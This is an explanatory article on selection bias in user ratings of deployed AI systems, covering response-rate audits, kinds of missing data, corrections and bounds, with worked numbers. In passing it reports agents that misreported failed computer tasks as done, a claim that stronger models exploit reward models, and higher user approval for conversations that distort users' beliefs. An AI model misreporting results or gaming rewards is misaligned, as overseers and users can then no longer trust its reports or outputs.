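# Selection bias and missing feedback in outcome data from deployed AI systems

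## What goes missing between a task and its recorded outcome

Outcome data from a deployed AI system, meaning one in real use rather than under test, are records of how its work turned out for the people who asked for it. They include ratings, complaints, and edits that users kept or deleted. Every task in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, comes with a label giving the correct answer, but hardly any task in real use does. Someone asks for a recipe or a bug fix, takes the answer or ignores it, and moves on. The company keeps a log of the exchange but no record of whether the answer was any good.

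Explicit feedback is a verdict that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that an analyst reads as a verdict, such as copying an answer, keeping an edit or rephrasing a request. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but much rarer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyses nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google runs for its own developers. The 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of production traffic that users rate at "often below a few percent".

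Having verdicts on only a small share of tasks is a problem mainly because those verdicts aren't a random sample. If they were, a few hundred would be enough to estimate the success rate to within a few percentage points.

### Why companies want the data

Companies use outcome data to measure quality, for instance when choosing between two versions of a product, and to train the next version. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does both. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is far easier to simulate the computer a coding model works on than the person who oversees it. Training on real use removes the need to simulate that person. Cursor therefore serves a version of its Composer model to users, turns their responses into a training signal, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and releases it again, as often as every five hours.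 To compare versions, the team measured how often the model's edits stayed in the codebase (up 2.28%) and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13%).

The "RL" in the title stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the model towards outputs with higher rewards. People cannot score every trial output, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good a response is, and use its scores to train the AI system. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two steps. First, the reward model learns to take a prompt and a response, together called X, and return a score Ŷ(X) close to the user's true preference. The developers then tune the AI system to maximise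 the average of Ŷ(X) over its own responses, often with a penalty for straying far from the starting model.

Missing ratings can bias the first step, fitting the reward model. Let Y be 1 if a response satisfied the user and 0 if not. The developer wants to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), but fitting the model only to rated responses estimates P(Y = 1 | X, rated), the chance that a response satisfies the user given that somebody rated it. The second step then optimises the system against the reward model, including any error caused by the difference between these two probabilities.

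Developers differ in how much weight they give user behaviour in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a composite reward for chat models in a live product. Its main part is a model of curated preference data, and models that predict user behaviour play a supporting role because behavioural signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering. By contrast, the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that a reward model reduces varied human intentions to a fixed and lossy substitute, which a stronger system will learn to exploit. The team instead had a language model label engineers' replies to a coding assistant as positive, neutral or negative, and trained directly on the labelled stretches of work. The success rate on an internal software benchmark was 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for training that ignored the labels. Companies keep using patchy feedback because it can still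 improve results substantially.

### Where a piece of work drops out

Take a single bug. An invoice export prints the wrong date for customers in some time zones, and a developer has to fix it.

A developer who finds a bug may never give it to the AI system, perhaps because the fix is two lines long or because the system botched a similar one last month. The company's log then has no record of the bug, since it includes only delegated tasks, meaning those that a person chose to give to the AI system instead of doing them another way. This can happen even in a controlled experiment. Developers in a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, held some tasks back.

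Suppose she does hand it over. The assistant returns a patch, and she reads it, merges it and closes the window. This is silence, the absence of explicit feedback on a task. Her behaviour might still carry implicit feedback. *The Verification Horizon* treats moving straight on to a new requirement as implicit approval of the last answer, and rewording the same requirement as implicit rejection. These rules only work if the user sends another message. About a third of the conversations in the Google logs consisted of a single request, so in those cases Nam and colleagues had no reply from which to infer sentiment. Where replies do exist, most are uninformative. The Qwen Team's labels were 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

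If she does leave a rating, the record must still pass through the pipeline, the storage rules and filters between the product and the analyst. Privacy settings cause some of the losses. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), which covers the company's consumer products, Anthropic ordinarily uses chats to improve its models only with users' permission, with exceptions such as conversations flagged for safety review. It excludes incognito chats. If a user clicks the thumbs button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, so rating a conversation affects whether a record of it exists later.

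In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) traced about 14 months of rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that the share about software development fell. They could not tell whether the cause was a change in people's behaviour, in the mix of users, or in the mix of users who rate conversations.

Analysts also discard records, usually for sensible reasons. Nam and colleagues kept only developers with more than ten requests, a cut-off based on the median, to avoid noise from people trying the tool out. This also removed anyone who tried it a few times and gave up. In a test of their correction method, Morandi and Viswanathan grouped 20,000 interactions by topic and dropped 9,768 that fitted no group well enough. Cursor at one time threw out training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, which specifically removed failures.

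The last loss of feedback happens after the conversation ends. Three weeks later, a customer in Samoa complains that the date is still wrong. The developer fixes it by hand and does not go back to the old chat to change her verdict. She may also stop using the assistant altogether. Nam and colleagues compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that developer sent any requests in the next four. The correlation was weak (0.15), and people abandon tools for many reasons, but those who left had tended to be more negative. Later logs therefore overrepresent developers who were content enough to stay.

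These losses compound because a rating of the invoice fix reaches an analyst only if the developer delegates the task and responds to the result, the company keeps the conversation, and the analyst does not filter it out. A success rate computed from the ratings that remain describes only the tasks that met all these conditions.

### Which outcome, and over which tasks

Anyone correcting for missing verdicts first has to decide whether the missing verdict is user satisfaction or task success. On the day of the merge, the developer was satisfied with a patch that was wrong. A thumbs-up from her would have accurately recorded her satisfaction, but it would have been wrong to count it as task success.

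How often user satisfaction and task success diverge depends heavily on the setting. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), AI agents handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers, and a program checked whether each task had succeeded, mostly by inspecting the resulting database. Three people then rated 150 of the transcripts without knowing the results. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed. The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so in this sample a satisfied rating did not help predict success.

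Those raters were reading somebody else's conversation and had no flight of their own at stake, and the sample was not a natural mix of tasks, so the 57.5% should not be taken as a rate for real customers. But the same study also found a gap in maths tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 were verifiably incorrect.

Satisfaction seems to track task success more closely in coding. *TOM-SWE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between solving a software task and user satisfaction for one agent. Some failed attempts still earned high satisfaction, and a manual reading of 44 of them found that the agent got credit for a careful process. The most likely reason for the difference is what the rater can see. Bodhwani and colleagues also used LLM judges, language models that grade another model's output. Tasks failed in 40.2% of all conversations, in 32.7%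 of those that a judge rated favourably after seeing only the dialogue, and in 20.0% of those that a judge rated favourably after also seeing the goal and the agent's actions. A developer who can run the code is closer to the judge that saw the agent's actions, while a traveller who has to trust that the agent changed the booking is closer to the one that saw only the dialogue.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits and preferences. It found that some fully completed tasks left the user dissatisfied. It also found failed tasks that seemed done, either because the agent had rightly stopped where the user wanted it to or because it had misreported the result.

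The right target depends on what the company needs to know. A company worried about people abandoning its product has reason to measure satisfaction, while one that sells automated refunds should measure whether the refunds went through. Satisfaction also has a problem as a training target, because Sharma and colleagues found higher approval ratings for conversations with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In the running example below, the outcome Y is 1 if the task satisfied the user and 0 if it did not, whether or not anyone recorded it.

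The true success rate, q, also depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose users give an assistant 10,000 tasks in a month and are satisfied with the result on 8,000 of them. Over these logged tasks, q is 80%. Suppose the same users had another 5,000 tasks that they didn't delegate, and the assistant would have handled 2,000 of those to their satisfaction. Over all the tasks they could have delegated, q is 10,000 out of 15,000, or 67%. The 80% figure is the right one for judging the current service, and the 67% figure is the right one for deciding whether to route all such work to the assistant.

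The choice of denominator matters inside a product too. Cursor reported that a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the model had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users may well prefer the new version, because fewer bad suggestions interrupt them. But the accept rate alone would greatly overstate how much more useful code they got.

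### Three kinds of missingness

Once the target is fixed, the analyst needs to know why some outcomes were recorded and others were not. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin gave this problem its standard form by asking when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. For likelihood and Bayesian methods, he required that the data be missing at random, in a technical sense, and that the parameters of the missingness process be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. For inferences based on sampling distributions, he required that the data be missing at random and that the observed data be "observed at random". The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* presents the three kinds of missing data that analysts now distinguish. The example of 10,000 tasks and 8,000 satisfied users can illustrate each kind, and in every version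 below the company receives exactly 360 ratings.

Outcomes are missing completely at random if every task is equally likely to have its outcome recorded. If the product asks for feedback on a random 3.6% of tasks and every user replies, the company gets about 288 thumbs-up and 72 thumbs-down. That is 80% positive, with a sampling error of about four points either way. The missing data make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

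Outcomes are missing at random if their chance of being recorded depends only on things the analyst observes. Despite the name, the pattern need not look random. Suppose half of 10,000 tasks are coding, where 90% of users are satisfied, and half are writing, where 70% are. The rating buttons are more prominent in the code editor, so users rate 6% of coding tasks but only 1.2% of writing tasks. Within each type, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Of the 360 ratings, 312 are positive, or 87%. The analyst can recover the true rate of 80% by weighting the positive share within each type by that type's share of all tasks.

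Outcomes are missing not at random if their chance of being recorded depends on the outcome itself, even after the analyst adjusts for everything observed. In the running example, the response rate is 2% among satisfied users (r1) and 10% among dissatisfied users (r0), so the reporting ratio κ = r0/r1 is 5. The 8,000 satisfied users leave 160 thumbs-up and the 2,000 dissatisfied users leave 200 thumbs-down. The observed positive share, p, is therefore 160 out of 360, or 44%, although the system satisfies 80% of its users.

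Knowing the task type hardly helps here, because the distortion occurs within each type and reweighting by type can't correct it. If the same 2% and 10% apply to coding and to writing, the positive share is 64% among coding ratings and 32% among writing ratings, and weighting the two types equally yields 48%.

Morandi and Viswanathan treat feedback on language models as missing not at random because dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. They cite a deployment in which 34% of the ratings were positive, while the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. The 83% comes from a correction method rather than a count of checked outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, but a gap of that size is consistent with the arithmetic above.

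An analyst can't tell from the 360 ratings alone which kind of missingness produced them. The 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down could come from a system that satisfies 80% of its users, or from one that satisfies 44% and whose satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate. For data missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends investigating what causes the gaps, or running what-if scenarios to see how much the answer changes.

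## Finding out who gives feedback and on which tasks

An analyst can start investigating missing feedback with the company's own logs. Most tasks have no recorded outcome, but the logs still contain each task's type, the product it came through, the length of the conversation and the age of the user's account. The analyst can use these features to compute the response rate for any group of tasks and to check whether the tasks with ratings resemble the rest.

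### The response-rate audit

The audit consists of two comparisons. The first is a table of response rates by task type, user group, interface, conversation length and position in the conversation. The second compares the mix of rated tasks with the mix of all tasks on every feature known for both.

Take the running example again, with half the tasks coding (90% of users satisfied), half writing (70%), and response rates of 2% for satisfied and 10% for dissatisfied users in both. The audit would look like this:

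| | Coding | Writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Thumbs-down | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Response rate | 2.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of all tasks | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of all ratings | 39% | 61% | 100% |

People who use the assistant for writing respond more often than coders because more of them are dissatisfied, and dissatisfied users respond more. Among equally satisfied users, the two groups respond at the same rate. Response rates alone can't separate a difference in willingness to respond from a difference in how well the tasks went.

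Similar response rates across task types don't rule out bias in the ratings. If a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates r1 and r0, the overall response rate is q × r1 + (1 − q) × r0. With r1 = 2%, r0 = 10% and 80% of users satisfied with both coding and writing, the response rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% for both. The rated tasks would then have the same mix of task types as the full log, but only 44% of the ratings would be positive. Similar rates across the tabulated features are evidence that those features don't predict who responds, but the outcome still might, as might something missing from the log, such as how much was at stake for the user.

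A table of uneven response rates is still useful because it shows which groups the ratings over- and underrepresent, and any later correction has to start from those groups. The analyst should put tasks that nobody could have rated in a separate row. If a company sells its assistant both as an app with thumbs buttons and as a programming interface without them, the interface has a response rate of zero by design, and the app's ratings are not direct evidence of how the assistant performs there. Response rates for small groups are also unreliable. At a rate of 3.6%, a group of 200 tasks yields about seven ratings, but chance alone could easily make that three or twelve. The analyst should also count raters as well as ratings, since forty thumbs-down from one user reflect only one person's opinion.

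Longer conversations are more likely to contain a rating because they have more answers to rate. If each answer has a 1% chance of being rated, a conversation with twenty answers has an 18% chance of containing a rating, compared with 1% for a conversation with one answer. Long conversations are therefore overrepresented among those with ratings, and some of them are long because the assistant kept getting things wrong. Knowing which answer the user rated helps, but not every dataset records this. In the thumbs data used in *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, each rating applies to the whole conversation.

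It is also useful to tabulate whether the product asked for the feedback. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) mentions a 2019 proposal by Hancock and colleagues to estimate a user's satisfaction during the conversation and ask for feedback only when the estimate is low. This is a sensible way to collect corrections, but it would overrepresent unhappy users in the log, and an analyst who didn't know about the rule would mistake their feedback for the opinion of users in general.

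### Clicks and written comments

Published response rates vary widely, largely because studies count different things. The 0.6% from Google's coding assistant is the share of answers that developers rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Other researchers look for feedback in what users type. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* focuses on unsolicited remarks like those people make in ordinary conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats every user message after the first as possible feedback on the previous answer. Its coarsest set of labels separates messages that contain any feedback, explicit or implicit, from those that contain none.

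The best-known count of written feedback comes from WildFeedback, a 2024 dataset. Its makers searched about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations automatically and found feedback in 38,992 of them, or 3.8%. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite the figure as a sign of how little people tell these systems, and add that much of what users did write was ambiguous or incomplete. (Nikhil Sharma leads this team. The first author of *Who's in Charge?* is Mrinank Sharma.)

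The Qwen Team found a much higher rate, labelling 23.5% of engineers' replies to a coding assistant as positive or negative. Much of the difference probably comes from the denominators. WildFeedback's total covers whole conversations, including any in which the user never wrote a second message, whereas the Qwen Team labelled only replies. The engineers were also working on tasks they had to finish. Both figures depend on what the labelling model counted as feedback, and WildFeedback's data also comes from the models and user habits of a few years ago. A company that wants to know its own response rate will have to measure it, counting clicks and written remarks separately because the same user may give one and never the other.

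### Why people give up without complaining

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about why users don't give feedback, which response rates don't explain. Eleven came from large technology companies and universities and used chat assistants for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like clothing recommendations or facts.

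When a conversation went wrong, people most often began by repeating or rephrasing the request. If that failed, they restarted the chat, tried a different assistant or did the job themselves. One person stopped giving feedback once the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Another abandoned a task after 15 to 20 minutes without success. Several of the less experienced users had not known they could give feedback.

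To organise these accounts, Sharma and colleagues used the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which describe how people cooperate in conversation: they try to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. The team identified four barriers to good feedback, each with a failure on the assistant's side and a matching one on the user's:

- Common ground. The assistant loses track of the goal, which ten of the 16 people had experienced, and the user walks away from the conversation.
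- Verifiability. The assistant makes things up, checking is laborious, and the user settles for a quick look.
- Communication. The assistant doesn't ask what the user meant, and the user can't put into words what is wrong with the answer.
- Informativeness. The assistant does too little or too much, and the user types something like "try again".

Much of this silence follows failure, which is a concern for anyone auditing ratings. People who restart the chat or write the code by hand have had a bad result but left no complaint. Some participants said they accept a mediocre answer and repair it themselves, and treating copying as approval would count those cases as successes. The verifiability barrier is different because the user may not know whether the task succeeded, so a rating would be a guess. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is or provide an estimate of the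 reporting ratio, but they do make it unsafe to assume that unhappy users speak up.

The same team then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program resembling ChatGPT with extra tools, to test whether a different interface would improve the feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a turn, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of model-generated questions to help them work out what they wanted changed. Twenty people each completed two writing tasks from their own experience, such as a fellowship application. They used ChatGPT for one task and FeedbackGPT for the other, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message in which a user evaluated or corrected an earlier answer.

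With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%, and the share specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%. The average message grew from 242 characters to 585. Clarity did not improve significantly (78% to 85%), and people still wrote messages like "Need one more version". Participants did not rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

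The model failed about as often in both conditions, so the interface probably caused the improvement. But the experiment is limited evidence about response rates. The tasks required feedback because the model could not know the participants' personal experiences, so participants could not stay silent as users usually can. The researchers describe the feedback as more frequent, but the volume they report is characters per message. If that count includes the passages that the system automatically attached to users' comments, users didn't write some of the extra text. The participants were also volunteers, recruited mainly through technology companies and universities, and the researchers note a selection bias in who volunteered and finished.

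There is good reason to record the interface version in the audit, since the feedback buttons changed what people sent in one experiment. When a company redesigns its rating panel, the mix of ratings may shift even if the model stays the same. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, argues that feedback features amplify some perspectives over others. Because the survey covered only people who had used these features, it is a better guide to what the features invite than to what everyone else would have sent.

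### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Researchers can work around the low click rate by inferring satisfaction for everyone who keeps talking. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, so their study does not depend on who chose to press a button. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, they labelled interactions Good, Bad or Unknown based on the user's follow-up message. David Deming, one of the researchers, explains in *chatgpt really does offer mundane* that GPT-5 classified the messages one at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

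By mid-2025, Good interactions were more than four times as common as Bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was about seven to one for conversations involving self-expression and about two to one for technical help and for multimedia, which includes making images.

A four-to-one ratio of Good to Bad means that 80% of the interactions labeled Good or Bad were Good. The ratio leaves out interactions labeled Unknown, so it would be the same whether they made up a tenth of all interactions or nine tenths. Like any measure based on the next message, it also leaves out people who stopped writing.

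The labels are also hard to check. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* compares its classifiers with human judgements on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The human annotators' agreement with each other about interaction quality was only slightly better than chance. They reached 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.46 for the topic of the conversation. This statistic can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if nearly all the items fall into one category. The annotators may therefore have agreed on most conversations, but the low score still means that the classifier had no firm human standard to match.

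Small classification errors matter a lot when most messages are neutral. Suppose that out of 1,000 follow-up messages, 50 express pleasure, 50 express annoyance and 900 are neutral. A classifier that gets the first two groups right but mistakes 5% of the neutral messages for pleased ones will label 95 messages Good and 50 Bad. The product will then appear to please people almost twice as often as it annoys them, even though the true numbers are equal.

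Thumbs ratings offer some support for the classifier's results. In a passage that National Review quotes, Chatterji and colleagues report that "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, rate higher than others both on the classifier and in direct user feedback. The agreement between these two imperfect measures is useful for comparing uses, but it is much weaker evidence for the overall level of satisfaction, because both could miss people who leave without clicking or typing anything.

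The topic figures also show why an audit should track the mix of tasks over time. Deming reports that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year. Technical help had one of the lowest ratios of Good to Bad, so that decline alone would have raised the overall ratio, even if no single topic improved. Multimedia, which also had a low ratio, grew over the same period and would have lowered the overall ratio. Ratios by topic and month would be needed to separate improvements in the model from changes in what users asked for.

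### Whether feedback is mostly complaints

Many people who work with ratings assume that users respond mainly when something goes wrong, and some evidence supports this. Only 34% of ratings were positive in the deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, and the Qwen Team's labelled replies contained almost six negative messages for every positive one. Engineers correcting a coding assistant have a practical reason to mention a fault, since they want the next attempt to be better, but little reason to say thanks.

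On other products, such as ChatGPT, positive follow-ups far outnumber negative ones. Meta found that the ratio of positive to negative feedback on its chat models varies with what people use them for. In 2009, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou described the typical pattern of Amazon reviews as J-shaped, with many five-star reviews, a smaller number of one-star reviews and few in between. They gave two reasons: most people who buy a product expected to like it, and people with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than people with lukewarm ones. On eBay, unhappy buyers were more likely than happy ones to leave no feedback.

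The J shape makes the skew hard to describe with one number. When delighted and furious customers respond and mildly disappointed ones don't, the ratings may show roughly the right share of very bad experiences but miss many mediocre ones. Coding outcomes only as satisfied or dissatisfied hides this, because it groups the mildly and severely dissatisfied together even though their response rates differ.

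The arguments about complaints also tend to conflate the claim that most ratings are negative, which anyone can check by counting, with the claim that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, so that κ is above 1. The second claim can be true even when most ratings are positive. If 80% of ratings are positive, the system could be satisfying 95% of its users, with dissatisfied users five times as likely to respond, or only 57%, with satisfied users three times as likely to respond.

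The direction of the skew therefore has to be measured in each product, by finding out how tasks turned out when users left no feedback. A figure from another company is a poor substitute, and one from the same company may no longer hold after the rating panel is redesigned or a new group of customers arrives. The skew could also change as models improve. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that fewer people may then leave feedback about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings even if they had become no more common.

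### Ratings that come before the outcome

A rating usually records what the user thought on reading the answer. For example, someone who asks for help with a difficult message to an ex-partner can click thumbs-up on the draft before sending it, but whether it was a good message depends on what happens afterwards.

*Who's in Charge?* is the most direct evidence that this can matter. It found higher approval for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The difference appeared in every subject area, so it isn't simply that people rate some topics more generously.

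The researchers also looked at conversations in which that potential seemed to have become real, for example because the user came back and said so. The share of thumbs-up was well below average where users had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs or had acted on the assistant's words against their own values. Some of those who acted had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant and regretted it. But where users had come to believe something false and acted on it, the share of thumbs-up stayed above average. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to be annoyed with the assistant.

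The drop in approval partly reflects how the researchers found the cases. They searched for signs that included expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. They also searched only within single conversations, so a user who sent the message, regretted it and never reopened the chat would count as a merely potential case, possibly with the original thumbs-up still attached. The finding is good evidence that ratings can fall once users experience the consequences, but it doesn't show what share of early approvals would be reversed.

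The sample held more than 500,000 rated conversations, drawn month by month. The researchers warn that people chose to rate these conversations, and that problematic ones may be overrepresented. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, which did not depend on ratings, they found no case of a user actually adopting a moral judgement that wasn't their own. The smaller rated sample contained enough such cases to compute an approval rate. This difference is consistent with regretful users being unusually likely to leave a rating, but the comparison isn't clean, because the rated sample covers about a year and the other covers a single week in December 2025.

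Selection could also have raised the approval figures for the potentially harmful conversations. A user whose suspicions the assistant has just confirmed may be inclined to click thumbs-up, while one who found the same reply unsettling may leave without rating it. The measured approval rate would then be high even though users who gave no rating approved of these conversations no more than usual.

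Companies can deal with part of the timing problem by logging when each rating arrives and, where possible, when the result of the task becomes known. For the invoice fix, the company would record whether the developer clicked thumbs-up before or after the patch reached customers, then ask again after the patch had been in use for a few weeks. For a refund, it can check once the money should have arrived. Personal advice often has no obvious date for checking, so the company may only ever learn what the user thought while the answer was still on the screen.

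## Calculating how far an average of ratings can be off

The positive share among ratings depends on the true success rate and the reporting ratio. An analyst who knew the reporting ratio could therefore calculate the success rate from the ratings. The calculation assumes that satisfied users who respond click thumbs-up and dissatisfied users who respond click thumbs-down.

### From the ratings to the success rate

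Thumbs-up arrive on q·r1 of all tasks and thumbs-down on (1 − q)·r0, so the observed positive share is

p = q·r1 / (q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0)

The formula gives 1.6/3.6 = 44.4% for the running example. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by r1 gives p = q / (q + (1 − q)·κ), so p depends on the response rates only through their ratio, κ. If both groups responded three times as often, p would stay the same.

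Working backwards is easiest with odds, the number of positives per negative. The odds among the ratings are 160 to 200, or 0.8, while the odds among all tasks are 8,000 to 2,000, or 4. Because dissatisfied users are κ times likelier to respond, the ratings understate the odds by a factor of κ, and multiplying by κ restores them: q/(1 − q) = κ × p/(1 − p). Solving for q gives

q = κp / (κp + 1 − p)

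For p = 44.4%, the answer varies widely with κ:

| Reporting ratio κ | Success rate q | Response rate if satisfied, r1 | Response rate if dissatisfied, r0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 62% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.8% | 18% |

Ordinary sampling error is small by comparison. If the analyst knew that κ was exactly 5, chance variation in 360 ratings would leave q somewhere between about 76% and 83%. Changes in κ matter most when κ is small, because going from 1 to 2 moves the estimate by 17 points and going from 5 to 10 moves it by only 9. On a product where unhappy customers tend to keep quiet, κ would be below 1 and the correction would lower the estimated success rate, to 29% at κ = 0.5.

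### Why the counts cannot settle the matter

Every row of the table produces 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down from 10,000 tasks, and so do many combinations not in the table. If half the users were satisfied, response rates of 3.2% among satisfied users and 4% among dissatisfied users would give these counts. If 95% were satisfied, rates of 1.7% and 40% would give the same counts. A 40% response rate looks implausibly high for a thumbs button, but an analyst who rejects it is relying on general knowledge about how people behave, because the 360 ratings are consistent with it.

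The log contains two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but the analyst has three unknowns, q, r1 and r0. Splitting the tasks by type doesn't help by itself, because each type has its own two counts and three unknowns.

It does help to assume that r1 and r0 are the same for every type of task. In the running example, coding tasks receive 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and writing tasks receive 70 and 150. With shared response rates there are four counts and four unknowns, and solving the equations gives the correct values: r1 is 2%, r0 is 10% and the overall success rate is 80%. But the method is sensitive to differences in response rates between types. Suppose people who use the assistant for writing are a fifth more willing to respond, whether satisfied or not, so that writing tasks receive 84 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down. The same equations then give a success rate of 94%. If those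 users are a fifth less willing, the equations give 64%. The true rate is 80% in both cases, and κ is still 5 for both types of task.

### Bounds, with and without assumptions

An analyst can still use the ratings to rule out some values of the overall success rate. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the most cautious calculation, which assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates among rated and unrated tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. The analyst can get every part of that average from the data except the success rate among unrated tasks, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

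In the running example, 160 tasks succeeded, 200 failed, and the other 9,640 have unknown outcomes. So q is 1.6% if every silent user was dissatisfied and 98% if every silent user was satisfied. The gap between these bounds is 96.4 percentage points, which equals the share of tasks without a rating. Ten times as many tasks with the same response rate would therefore leave the gap unchanged.

Bounds this wide have put people off for a long time. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and Cochran later judged that the values it gave were too large to be useful. Manski, an economist who has worked on such bounds since the 1980s, thinks researchers should report them anyway and then add assumptions in the open. He calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve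 less belief. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this literature, similarly advises researchers to report how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. For the 360 ratings, such a report could look like this:

| Assumption about who responds | Range for the success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% to 98% |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to respond (κ ≥ 1) | 44% to 98% |
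| κ is between 1 and 10 | 44% to 89% |
| κ is between 2 and 5 | 62% to 80% |
| Both groups respond equally often (κ = 1) | 44% |

Anyone who reports the plain average of the ratings is making the assumption in the last row. It is attractive because it gives a single figure, but its general form is that data are missing at random, which Manski considers rarely credible for data collected by passive observation. The assumption in the second row is much weaker and still rules out every value below 44%.

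An analyst can sometimes limit how much response rates differ without knowing whether satisfied or dissatisfied users respond more. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that needs only a maximum ratio between the highest and lowest individual response probabilities. If that maximum is 5, κ could be anywhere from 1/5 to 5, and the success rate in the running example would lie between 14% and 80%. If the analyst also knew that dissatisfied users respond more, the lower bound would rise to 44%.

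Miratrix and colleagues narrow such ranges further with assumptions about the shape of the distribution. They used the mathematics scores of 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority who took a university admission test to estimate what the average would have been if every Aymara student had taken it. Allowing a ninefold difference in the chance of taking the test, they put the average between 410 and 591 points. Assuming also that scores are symmetric around their middle narrowed this to between 426 and 578. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings have no such shape, so the range for yes-or-no outcomes depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about κ.

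### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings is a natural response to an uncertain estimate, and with a random sample it works. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that explains why it fails here. Applied to ratings, it is

p − q = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, over all tasks, between having a rating and having a good outcome, f is the overall response rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all tasks. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

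The identity follows from algebra alone. Let R be 1 if a task has a rating and 0 if it doesn't. The average outcome among rated tasks is the average of R × Y over all tasks, divided by f. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of R and Y multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle factor.

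In the running example, f is 3.6%, so the middle factor is 5.17. The standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the correlation is −0.17. The product of all three is −0.356, the gap between 44.4% and 80%.

Meng converts such errors into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give the same mean squared error. The mean squared error is σ², or 0.16, for one random task and about 0.356², or 0.126, for the 360 ratings. The ratings therefore have an effective sample size of about 1.3. Checking whether one randomly chosen task satisfied the user, and reporting a success rate of 0% or 100% accordingly, would be almost as accurate by this measure as averaging all 360 ratings.

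If the company grows to a million tasks with the same response rates, it will have 36,000 ratings. The positive share will still be 44% and the effective sample size will still be 1.3, but the conventional margin of error will shrink from about five percentage points to half a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

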